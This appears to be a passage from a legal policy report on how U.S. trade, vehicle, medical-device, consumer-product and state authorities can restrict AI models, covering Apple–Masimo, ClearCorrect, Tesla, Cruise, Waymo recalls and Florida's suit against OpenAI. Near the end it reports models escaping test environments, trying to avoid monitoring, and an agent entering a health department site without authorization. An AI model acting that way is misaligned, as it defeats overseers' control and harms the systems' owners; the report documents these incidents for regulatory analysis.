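Meanwhile, Apple had asked Customs to approve a watch whose software turned the feature off. Customs decides whether a redesigned product falls under an exclusion order, usually after hearing both sides, and Morrison Foerster's *Second Bite at the Cherry* describes this as typically the fastest way to settle the question. Masimo tried to reactivate the feature with jailbreaking software, but Customs approved the redesign on January 12, 2024. Apple was also asking a court to suspend the ban for the rest of its appeal, and Masimo cited the approval in opposing this request. The court refused to suspend the ban, and on January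 18 Apple began selling its Series 9 and Ultra 2 watches without the feature, according to iDrop News' *The Watch Is Won*.

Apple's second redesign restored the watch's oxygen feature. The patents describe a "user-worn device" with processors that produce the oxygen measurement. In the new version, the watch only collects light readings, and the owner's iPhone, which is not worn, calculates and displays the oxygen level.

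Customs changed its ruling on this design. In January 2025, after hearing both companies, it found that the watch and a paired iPhone would together infringe. Apple could not appeal directly, so it planned to import a few of the watches, let Customs seize them, and challenge the seizure in the Court of International Trade, according to a brief that Apple (2025) filed in the main case. Instead, on August 1, Customs decided that the order did not cover the watch itself. Apple then used a software update to restore the feature on watches it had already sold.

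Masimo sued Customs, alleging in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that the agency let Apple "bypass" the ban through a one-sided process. Apple says it discussed only logistics with Customs, such as the time and place of the shipments. Even if that is true, Customs reversed a contested ruling without hearing Masimo, which had won it.

The Commission's lawyers argued that Masimo should have come to the Commission. Masimo did, and in November 2025 the Commission opened a new proceeding that also covered watches Apple had updated after selling them (*Notice of a Commission Determination to Institute a Combined Modification and Enforcement* proceeding). The judge in Masimo's lawsuit paused the case and in December denied as moot Masimo's request to block imports (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Watch Imports Continue as Judge Rejects Ban in Paused Case*, 2025).

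On March 18, 2026, Administrative Law Judge Monica Bhattacharyya found that Apple's redesigned watch did not infringe, either alone or paired with an iPhone (*Notice of Recommended Determination on Modification and Enforcement Initial Determination*, 2026). The next day, the Federal Circuit upheld the original exclusion order. On April 17, the Commission let Bhattacharyya's finding stand and closed the case (U.S. International Trade Commission, *Certain Light-Based Physiological Measurement Devices and Components Thereof*, 2026). In July, the full Federal Circuit declined to rehear Apple's appeal (Kass, *Full Fed. Circ. Won't Review Apple's ITC Loss Against Masimo*, 2026).

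Masimo therefore has a valid order against a design that Apple no longer imports. Masimo, now owned by the medical company Danaher, could appeal the April decision to the Federal Circuit, as Brittain (2026) noted in *Apple defeats bid for new Apple Watch import ban*, but the law allowed it only 60 days. Even a successful appeal would have had limited value, because the patents expire in 2028, according to iDrop News. In practice, the ban led Apple to sell watches without one feature for about 19 months. Mintz's *Federal Circuit Affirms ITC Exclusion Order Against Apple Watch* advises patent owners to seek damages in court as well, because a company can avoid an import ban by redesigning its product. Masimo had sought damages over other patents, and in late 2025 a jury awarded it $634 million. Apple said it would appeal.

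In May 2026 the Commission barred only the chips that the Chinese chipmaker Innoscience had made before an approved redesign (Weld 2026, *ITC Bars Import Of Innoscience Chips Made Before Redesign*). Innoscience had its redesign approved before the order, whereas Apple spent more than two years after its ban establishing that its second redesign was lawful. A company that expects to lose can therefore benefit from presenting a redesign early.

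### ClearCorrect and imports of data

Section 337 applies to the import of "articles." In a 2015 case about plastic teeth aligners, the Federal Circuit decided that data sent electronically is not an article.

ClearCorrect's American office scanned models of a patient's teeth and sent the data to an affiliate in Pakistan. Staff there designed a series of digital models, each with the teeth slightly closer to their final position, and sent them back over the internet. The American office 3D-printed the models and molded the aligners around them. Align Technology, which makes Invisalign, held patents on these methods. In 2014 the Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models, including by electronic transmission, but suspended the order during the appeal.

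The Federal Circuit reversed the Commission 2–1 in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015). Chief Judge Prost concluded that "articles" means "material things," relying on dictionaries from around the time of the Tariff Acts of 1922 and 1930 and on the rest of the statute. Section 337 lets the government seize goods and turn them away at ports, which it can't do with a transmission. Exclusion was the only remedy until 1974, when Congress added cease-and-desist orders as a milder alternative. Prost reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have covered imports that the original law gave officials no way to stop. She also criticized the Commission for omitting the limiting words "in the importation of goods" when it quoted a 1922 Senate report.

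Judge O'Malley agreed and added a broader reason, that Congress would have said so if it had meant a trade agency to regulate internet traffic.

Judge Newman dissented. Another section of the Tariff Act defines an article to include "any commodity," and Customs had held in 1998 that software sent into the country over the internet was an import. She found it illogical that the Commission could stop software on a disc but not the same software sent online, and wrote that the majority had locked the agency into "technological antiquity." In response to the point about ports, she noted that ClearCorrect had an American office, so the Commission could enforce an order against the company without intercepting anything. This answers the practical objection well, and it would apply equally to a foreign AI developer with an American subsidiary. It does less to explain why a law built around seizing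 goods at the border should cover data.

In March 2016, the full Federal Circuit refused to rehear *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC*, although trade groups for film studios, record companies and publishers had supported a rehearing. Three judges wrote that any change to the law was up to Congress. A bill from the 2011–2012 Congress would have given the U.S. International Trade Commission authority over digital imports, but it did not pass. The Commission withdrew its orders against ClearCorrect, and nobody asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

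Lawyers have since asked whether the end of Chevron deference reopens the question. Under that doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The change probably does not help the Commission, because the ClearCorrect court had found the statute clear and given the agency's reading no weight. The Commission lost when it could still argue for deference under Chevron, and it no longer has that argument. *Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions in place, and Judge Stark's opinion in the Apple case repeated the "material things" definition in March 2026.

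The change matters more for a related ruling, *Suprema v. ITC*, which the full Federal Circuit decided 6–4 in August 2015. Suprema, a Korean company, shipped fingerprint scanners to the United States without the software needed to run them. An American customer, Mentalix, wrote that software with Suprema's help, and the combination infringed a patent. The court let the Commission bar the scanners because Suprema had encouraged the infringement, even though it happened after import. The judges deferred to the Commission in that case, so a company seeking to overturn the ruling now has a better argument. Eric Fues and Abhinav Garg, the lawyers Practical Law interviewed, think the result might not change. They point out that in 2025 the Federal Circuit rejected the Commission's reading of the domestic-industry rule as too narrow, so judges who decide for themselves may also widen the agency's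 reach.

### Four ways a model could enter the country

If a Chinese company runs a chatbot on servers in Shanghai and the chatbot infringes an American competitor's patent, only requests and answers cross the border. Under *ClearCorrect* neither is an article, so the Commission has nothing to exclude. It could exclude imported phones on which Americans use the chatbot only if the phones' maker had encouraged the infringement. The competitor can still sue in federal court, which Prost's opinion expressly left open, but some method patents could not be enforced there either, as in the BlackBerry case.

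*ClearCorrect* almost exactly covers the case of model weights downloaded from abroad. Some of Align's patent claims concerned data sets that the Pakistani affiliate had produced abroad by a patented method. A developer that trains a model abroad by a patented method and posts the weights online is doing much the same thing.

The result could differ if the weights were imported on a portable drive, because the ClearCorrect court distinguished transmissions from data on a physical medium such as a disk or thumb drive. The Commission could bar the drives if the weights on them infringed, but this would accomplish little while anyone could still download the same file. A complainant might argue that one imported drive gives the Commission jurisdiction to issue a cease-and-desist order that also covers downloads. In 1998, in a case about imported computer equipment, the Commission issued a similar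 order that covered software sent electronically. Prost's opinion makes this approach doubtful because it rejects the idea that a cease-and-desist order can cover imports that an exclusion order could not.

An imported phone, pair of smart glasses or robot is an article, so the Commission can bar it if the AI model stored on it infringes a patent. Fues and Garg call these devices "AI-first products" and expect them to be the main basis for AI cases. *Artificial Intelligence at the Border* (Garg and Fues, 2024) also considers a manufacturer that ships medical scanners without AI software and then helps American hospitals install it. Under *Suprema*, that company could still face an exclusion order. Fues and Garg represent clients in such cases and have some interest in predicting more of them, but their reading follows from the two decisions.

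Copyright would be harder to use. Fues and Garg give the example of an imported guitar amplifier whose AI software, trained on copyrighted songs, composes riffs. If a court considers the training fair use, as Judge Alsup did in Anthropic's case, the songs' owner would probably win only if the amplifier reproduced the songs.

The device maker could also copy Apple's approach and move the infringing step elsewhere. If a patent covers glasses that identify objects with a model stored in the frame, the company could run the model on a server in Singapore and have the glasses send it pictures. The new glasses might not infringe, and the Commission could not block the server's answers. The glasses would be slower and would need an internet connection. A carefully written patent could prevent this workaround by covering the glasses and the server together as one system. Under the BlackBerry ruling,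 customers would be using that system in the United States, and the complainant would have to show that the maker encouraged them to infringe.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that run AI models, and the Commission has handled chip disputes since the 1980s. Practical Law lists at least five complaints from 2025 over AI-related hardware, including chips used in self-driving cars and cables that connect computers in AI data centers.

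An order against servers would not withdraw a model, because the machines already in American data centers would keep running and the developer could rent capacity from a cloud company that uses other hardware. It might slow the developer's growth or delay its next model. A limited order may not cover all the servers that contain an infringing chip. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the Commission could not use a limited order to bar phones made by companies that the complainant had not named, even though the phones contained infringing Qualcomm chips. To block all the servers, a patent owner would have to name every importer or meet the stricter test for a general order. A shortage of AI servers would also give the Commission and the president strong public-interest reasons to delay or reject the ban.

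### Copied and distilled models

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have filed a Commission complaint over a copied or distilled AI model, even though Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models.

A developer might have a good claim if a rival stole its weights. The Commission treats trade secret theft as an unfair act, even when it happens abroad. In 2011 the Federal Circuit upheld a ban on railway wheels from TianRui, a Chinese company that had used an American firm's secret manufacturing process in China. The complainant in such a case does not need a patent but generally has to show that the imports substantially injure an American industry or threaten to.

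Distillation is harder to fit into trade-secret law, because the rival learns from answers that the developer sells to its customers. The developer could argue that collecting those answers in bulk through fake accounts, in breach of its terms, is an unfair act in itself. The statute is worded broadly enough to allow this argument, but the Commission does not appear to have ruled on it.

A developer that won this argument would still need to identify an imported physical article. The Commission could bar household robots that a Chinese company shipped to California with a distilled model inside. Under *ClearCorrect*, it would have no jurisdiction if the company offered the same model through a website or posted the weights for download.

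## Safety recalls of products that run on software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods. Each can press a company to recall a product, which generally means telling owners about a defect and then repairing the product, replacing it or refunding its price. If the defect is in software, the repair is usually an update, and the product stays in use.

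### How vehicle recalls work

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to recall vehicles and vehicle equipment with defects that create an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that broke, often under overloaded pickups, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation. Failures caused by owners' misuse count if the manufacturer could reasonably have expected the misuse. The government does not have to identify the engineering cause. This would help it in a case about AI, since engineers often can't explain why a trained system made a particular mistake.

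NHTSA announced in 2016 that it considers software to be vehicle equipment, including updates that owners install after buying the car.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. The manufacturer chooses between repair, replacement and refund, so it can keep a repairable product on the market. When NHTSA suspects a defect first, it investigates and then usually asks the company to file a recall. Most companies agree. If one refuses, the agency must issue an initial decision, hold a public meeting and make a final decision before it can order the recall. If the company still refuses, the government has to prove the defect to a judge.

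Forcing a recall can take years. The government sued General Motors in 1983 over brakes that it said made about 1.1 million cars skid, and lost the final appeal in 1988. NHTSA began investigating airbag inflators made by ARC Automotive in 2015 and asked for a recall of about 67 million of them in April 2023. ARC refused, and the agency still had not made a final decision at the end of 2024. Companies that lose can face fines of more than $100 million, which is one reason few refuse a recall.

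A recall does not prohibit owners from driving an unrepaired car, although dealers may not sell a new one until they have fixed it.

### Tesla's updates

In 2023, Tesla recalled two driver-assistance programs that can steer and brake but need the driver's supervision. The February recall covered 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, which works on city streets. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the program could enter an intersection late in a yellow light, pause too briefly at a stop sign, handle changes in the speed limit badly or drive straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA asked for a recall on January 25, and Tesla agreed on February 7. The company knew of no injuries and fixed the program with a wireless update.

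Tesla told NHTSA that it disagreed with the agency's analysis, but it informed owners in its *Important Safety Recall* letter that it had decided a safety defect existed. A company can thus accept a recall to end a dispute without conceding much to the agency.

The December recall was larger and slower. It covered 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, a feature meant mainly for highways. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the feature, for example by not paying attention to the road. NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, 28 months before the recall, after eleven incidents involving emergency vehicles that had stopped on the road. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and suspended access only for drivers who repeatedly failed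 to pay attention.

Recalls carried out by wireless update reach a far larger share of cars than recalls that ask owners by letter to visit a dealer, many of which leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired. Tesla had completed the Autosteer recall on about 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

These figures measure how many cars received the update, not whether it worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, called a recall query, because updated cars were still crashing and had raised concerns in the agency's own tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that part of the fix applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse that part. In the original investigation, the agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable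 misuse apparently played a role.

NHTSA sometimes accepts a software update without a recall. In April 2026, after Tesla updated its software, the agency closed an investigation of nearly 2.6 million Teslas over a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports roughly 100 crashes, none of which caused injuries.

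### Cruise and the California permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it began to do so and dragged her along the road.

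The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. Its regulations allow this when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and there is "no set time for a suspension," according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order, the DMV also found that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise had five days to challenge the suspension, Times of San Diego reported. Two days after the suspension, the company paused driverless service everywhere.

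The federal recall came on November 7, when the taxis were already off the road, and covered 950 units of the driving software. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company had written an update that would have kept the taxi still after the October crash, and it promised to install the update before resuming driverless service. NHTSA had already opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

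The technical repair took about five weeks but did not bring the service back. Cruise restarted only supervised driving. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed for a separate recall, of 1,194 vehicles, gives the restart date as May 14, 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise had to regain the DMV's trust as well as fix its software, much as Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department in June 2026. The DMV could act so quickly because driverless cars need its permit to run on California's public roads.

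### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has recalled its driving software repeatedly as its fleet has grown.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Fix | Did cars leave the road? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Update, finished before the recall | No |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Update, finished before the recall | No |
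| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps, with a permanent fix to follow | No, but Waymo limited driving in bad weather |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Could drive at speed into freeway construction zones | Update to recognize the zones better and slow down | Off freeways for about five weeks |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | Still in development | Off freeways nationwide |
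| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could fail to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals | Update, finished November 6 | No |

Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it can update or restrict the whole fleet without waiting for customers. The developer of a hosted model is in a similar position. Most of Waymo's recalls therefore record changes the company had already made. Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerned school buses. For the flooding problem described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed the conditions under which its cars would drive while it worked on the software. That recall covered 3,791 robotaxis, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). NHTSA told Waymo in a letter that the agency still needed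 a description of the final remedy, but the cars could keep driving in the meantime.

The construction-zone problem shows how hard it can be to fix a trained system. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into work zones, and the company restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update made the cars prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards.

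Earlier corrective measures did not end incidents in closed lanes. Waymo recorded eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. There were no collisions or injuries. Another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. On November 11, the California DMV restricted Waymo's permit, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite the earlier measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

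The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips in all its markets, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It kept driving on other streets. The company filed the federal recall the following week, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). As with Cruise, the state's permit action and the company's own decision restricted operations before the recall did.

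The school-bus update may not have worked either. When Waymo announced that recall in December 2025, a school district wanted Waymo's cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure they would obey the law. Waymo chose a voluntary recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, and CBT News reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update. NHTSA does not have to approve a fix before a company relies on it, so the agency may find out that an update has failed only when further incidents occur.

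### When software is a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device largely by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify without any hardware. An image model is a device if a company sells it to check moles for skin cancer, but not if the company sells it to sort vacation photos. The FDA infers intent from advertising, labels, company statements and how the company distributes the product. By late 2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

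In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including billing and scheduling systems, many electronic health records and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to a disease. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors. To qualify, such a program

- must not analyze medical images or signals from a diagnostic instrument,
- must work with medical information such as symptoms or test results,
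- must support a health professional's decisions, and
- must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is a problem for large AI models because they can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. A doctor has something to check when a model cites the clinical guideline and the patient's test results, but not when it gives only a risk score.

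The FDA made its guidance more permissive in January 2026. It had previously expected software to offer doctors several options. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The agency also relaxed its policy on wellness products. In July 2025 it had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, because it considered a feature that estimated users' blood pressure to be a medical device. Whoop disagreed and kept the feature. Under the revised guidance, some wearable products can estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes without FDA review.

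### How the FDA removes a device

Most medical device recalls are voluntary, and the FDA's definition of a recall includes correcting a product without removing it. In 2024, for example, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pump because the app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The company had reports of 224 injuries. Its customers kept their pumps and installed a new version of the app.

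The FDA can also order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals to stop using it. The company can get a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can extend the order to a full recall. NHTSA has to complete its process before it can issue an order, so in principle the FDA can act much faster, but it has rarely used this power. With Philips Respironics, the FDA relied on a voluntary recall and, almost three years later, a consent decree.

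An outright ban takes longer. The FDA proposed in 2016 to ban devices that a Massachusetts school used to give students electric shocks when they hurt themselves or others. It finished the rule in 2020, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2021. Congress then changed the law to give the agency clearer authority.

For many AI products, the FDA can more easily argue that the company never had permission to sell the device. Most devices that pose more than a low risk need FDA authorization before they go on sale. If a company sells one without authorization, the agency can send a warning letter or ask a court for an injunction or a seizure order. It has to show that the product is a device, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

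### Therapy and health chatbots

Whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device depends heavily on what the company claims. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, letting users connect their medical records but saying that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Many therapy and companion apps promise better mood or less stress without mentioning depression. The exclusion for programs that advise doctors does not cover software that advises patients, so these companies rely mainly on the wellness exclusion or on the FDA's policy of leaving low-risk products alone.

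A company that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for anxiety disorders could not avoid medical device regulation by adding a disclaimer. The FDA would have a harder case against a general chatbot whose users ask about chest pains or suicidal thoughts. The developer surely knows that many users ask such questions, but that knowledge alone is weak evidence that it intends a medical use. The agency has not treated general-purpose models as medical devices.

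A panel of outside advisers to the FDA met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorized. Woebot, whose chatbot taught cognitive behavioral therapy techniques, had closed its app that June. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, which the agency had not yet worked out for large language models. Woebot had mostly used prewritten replies and had tested its product in clinical trials. A company can avoid those expenses by making no medical claims, so the current rules may favor untested products over tested ones.

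### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers any "article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for people to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. It excludes motor vehicles and medical devices, which prevents most overlap with the other two agencies. The CPSC can order a recall if a product has a "substantial product hazard." This usually means a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury, given the number of units sold and the severity of the risk. Injury includes death and serious or frequent illness. A company that learns of such a defect must report it within 24 hours.

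Nearly all CPSC recalls are voluntary. Companies that start a recall within 20 working days of reporting a problem can avoid a formal finding that the product is hazardous. The agency can also pressure a company by warning the public. In April 2021, after a child's death, it told families with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton called the warning misleading but recalled about 125,000 machines less than three weeks later. It offered refunds and added software that locks the treadmill after use and requires a passcode to unlock it.

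The agency has also accepted a purely remote fix. In 2014 Nest recalled 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence an alarm by waving at it might switch on by accident. Nest disabled the feature over the internet, and owners kept their alarms.

If a company fights a recall, the CPSC must hold a hearing before ordering one. Its case against Zen Magnets, which sold small, powerful magnets that injured children who swallowed them, began in 2012. An administrative law judge mostly ruled for the company, the commissioners reversed that ruling, and the case went through two federal courts before Zen recalled the magnets in 2021. For an imminent hazard, the CPSC can ask a federal court directly to stop sales and order a recall.

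### A chatbot, a toy and a home robot

A home robot is a consumer product. If one knocked over toddlers because its vision system failed to detect them, the CPSC could seek an ordinary recall. A model stored in the robot would be one of its component parts. The manufacturer could probably repair the robots with an update, but if no update worked, it would have to replace them or refund their price.

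An AI toy is also a consumer product, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) might have trouble showing that it poses a risk of injury. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and matches and how to light a match, and had discussed sexual topics in detail. Advice on lighting matches creates an ordinary physical hazard. Sexual conversation with a child is harmful, but the Consumer Product Safety Act covers physical injury and illness, so the CPSC would probably need evidence that the conversation makes children ill.

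The CPSC did not have to settle this. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models but left GPT-4o running for everyone else. The bear was back on sale within weeks, after what FoloToy described as a safety review.

A chatbot on a website is the hardest of the three to fit into the Consumer Product Safety Act, mainly because of the word "article." The Federal Circuit decided in *ClearCorrect* that the same word in trade law means a material thing. That decision does not bind the CPSC, which has a different statute, but the act also seems to be written for physical goods. It provides for inspecting factories, stopping shipments at ports and returning products for a refund. The best argument on the other side is that the definition also covers things people use without buying them, so a chatbot would not be excluded merely because it is free.

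Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia's suit against Character.AI would give limited support to an argument that the Consumer Product Safety Act covers AI models, because she treated the app's design as a product under liability law, which judges developed separately from the act. The CPSC does not appear to have recalled a chatbot or any other program sold without hardware.

### One model in several products

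Suppose a developer offers a hosted model through its own chatbot and also sells access to three companies. A carmaker uses the model to let drivers change lanes by voice command, a start-up uses it in an app to treat depression, and a toy company puts it in a talking bear.

| Product | Agency | Failure that could lead to a recall | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with voice commands | NHTSA | The car changes lanes into another vehicle | The carmaker updates or disables the command |
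| Depression app | FDA | The app encourages patients to harm themselves | The start-up adds safeguards or stops distributing the app |
| Talking bear | CPSC | The bear teaches children to light matches | The toy company adds a filter, changes models or pays refunds |
| General chatbot | Probably none | Any of these, in conversation | No recall |

In the first three cases the agency would deal with the company that sells the product. Under NHTSA's rules, the carmaker is responsible for defects in parts it installs at the factory, whoever supplied them. A developer that sells the same model to banks and law firms probably isn't a manufacturer of vehicle equipment. The FDA would look at the start-up's medical claims, which the developer did not make. A recall could therefore remove the model from the car, the app or the bear while the developer kept offering it elsewhere.

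Replacing the model is easiest for the toy company, which can connect the bear to another developer's model without anyone's permission. The start-up may need a new FDA authorization, because a different model could change how well the treatment works. The FDA can approve a plan for certain future changes in advance, but such plans are meant for updates that a company can specify and test, and they might not cover replacing the whole model.

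A recall could still lead the developer to change the model itself. If the same fault appeared in several carmakers' products, each carmaker would have to file its own recall and would press the developer for a repair. Because the model is hosted, the developer could fix all of the products with one correction on its servers, and might well apply it to the general chatbot too. With an open-weight model, each company would have to update its own copy, and a toy that never connects to the internet would have to go back to the maker.

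The rule on foreseeable misuse could matter a lot if a recall law ever covered general-purpose models. Developers often answer complaints about jailbreaks by saying that the user broke the terms of service. Under the 1975 decision on truck wheels, that would not be a sufficient defense, because every developer now expects users to attempt jailbreaks. Regulators would have to decide how many successful attempts amount to a defect. NHTSA can compare crashes with miles driven, but there is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for thousands of purposes.

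For now, recall law covers a model mainly when someone builds it into a car, a medical device or a household object. Dozens of state attorneys general have asked AI companies to set up their own recall procedures.

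## State attorneys general and state AI laws

A state attorney general can act against a chatbot without a recall statute by suing under general laws against deceptive business practices and public nuisances. A few legislatures have also written laws specifically for AI. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards, which appears to be the broadest order that any U.S. government has sought in court against an AI developer.

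### Why states can ask for broad orders

A state can sue to protect all of its residents, a power called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). An order that changes a product for millions of people therefore gives the state no more relief than it sued for, whereas a judge can protect a private plaintiff by ordering the developer to close one account. The limit that *CASA* placed on federal judges also doesn't apply in state courts.

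Most of these suits rely on consumer-protection statutes. Nearly every state has its own version of the FTC Act, and an attorney general can usually get an injunction without showing that any particular customer lost money. In Florida, the state can sue a company that has not yet broken the law but is likely to. Florida appeals courts have also generally presumed irreparable harm, the point private plaintiffs find hardest to prove, when a government seeks an injunction to protect the public.

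A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe streets. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order requiring whoever is responsible to end the problem. States and cities have tried to extend this law to dangerous products, with mixed results. Rhode Island's highest court threw out a case against makers of lead paint in 2008, partly because they no longer controlled the paint once it was on people's walls. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and held that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product. The Oklahoma reasoning would help AI developers whether they host a model or post its weights. The Rhode Island reasoning would help only those who had posted the weights, because the developer of a hosted model controls it every time someone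 uses it.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County's state circuit court on June 1, 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the defendants of advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while it helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and collected personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Its ten counts include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

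In June, Florida sought fairly ordinary remedies against OpenAI. It asked the judge to order the company to stop the unlawful practices, get parents' consent before collecting young children's data, and stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It also sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It did not ask the judge to take ChatGPT offline or to stop OpenAI from developing models.

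OpenAI moved the case to federal court. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), the company argued that the suit raised a federal question because it relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law. Florida answered that it was suing only under state law and had mentioned COPPA to show what counts as unfair. The federal court agreed with Florida and returned the case to Highlands County, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (September 10, 2026).

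That ruling decided only which court should hear the case. COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its rules, and OpenAI can still raise this as a defense in state court. The defense may fail, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that state claims can proceed if they match what COPPA requires.

### The motion to halt development

On September 28, less than three weeks after the case returned, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that went much further than the complaint. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, it would

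- bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails,
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT,
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards,
- prohibit misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and its habit of prolonging conversations.

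Much of the evidence for halting development came from OpenAI's own disclosures. Florida cited the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the code-sharing service RubyGems, attempted hacks of U.S. government websites, and an agent's unauthorized entry into an Australian health department site. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models, for example, escaped test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. To support its request about minors, Florida quoted researchers who had tested how ChatGPT talks to young users and concluded that "there are no guardrails."

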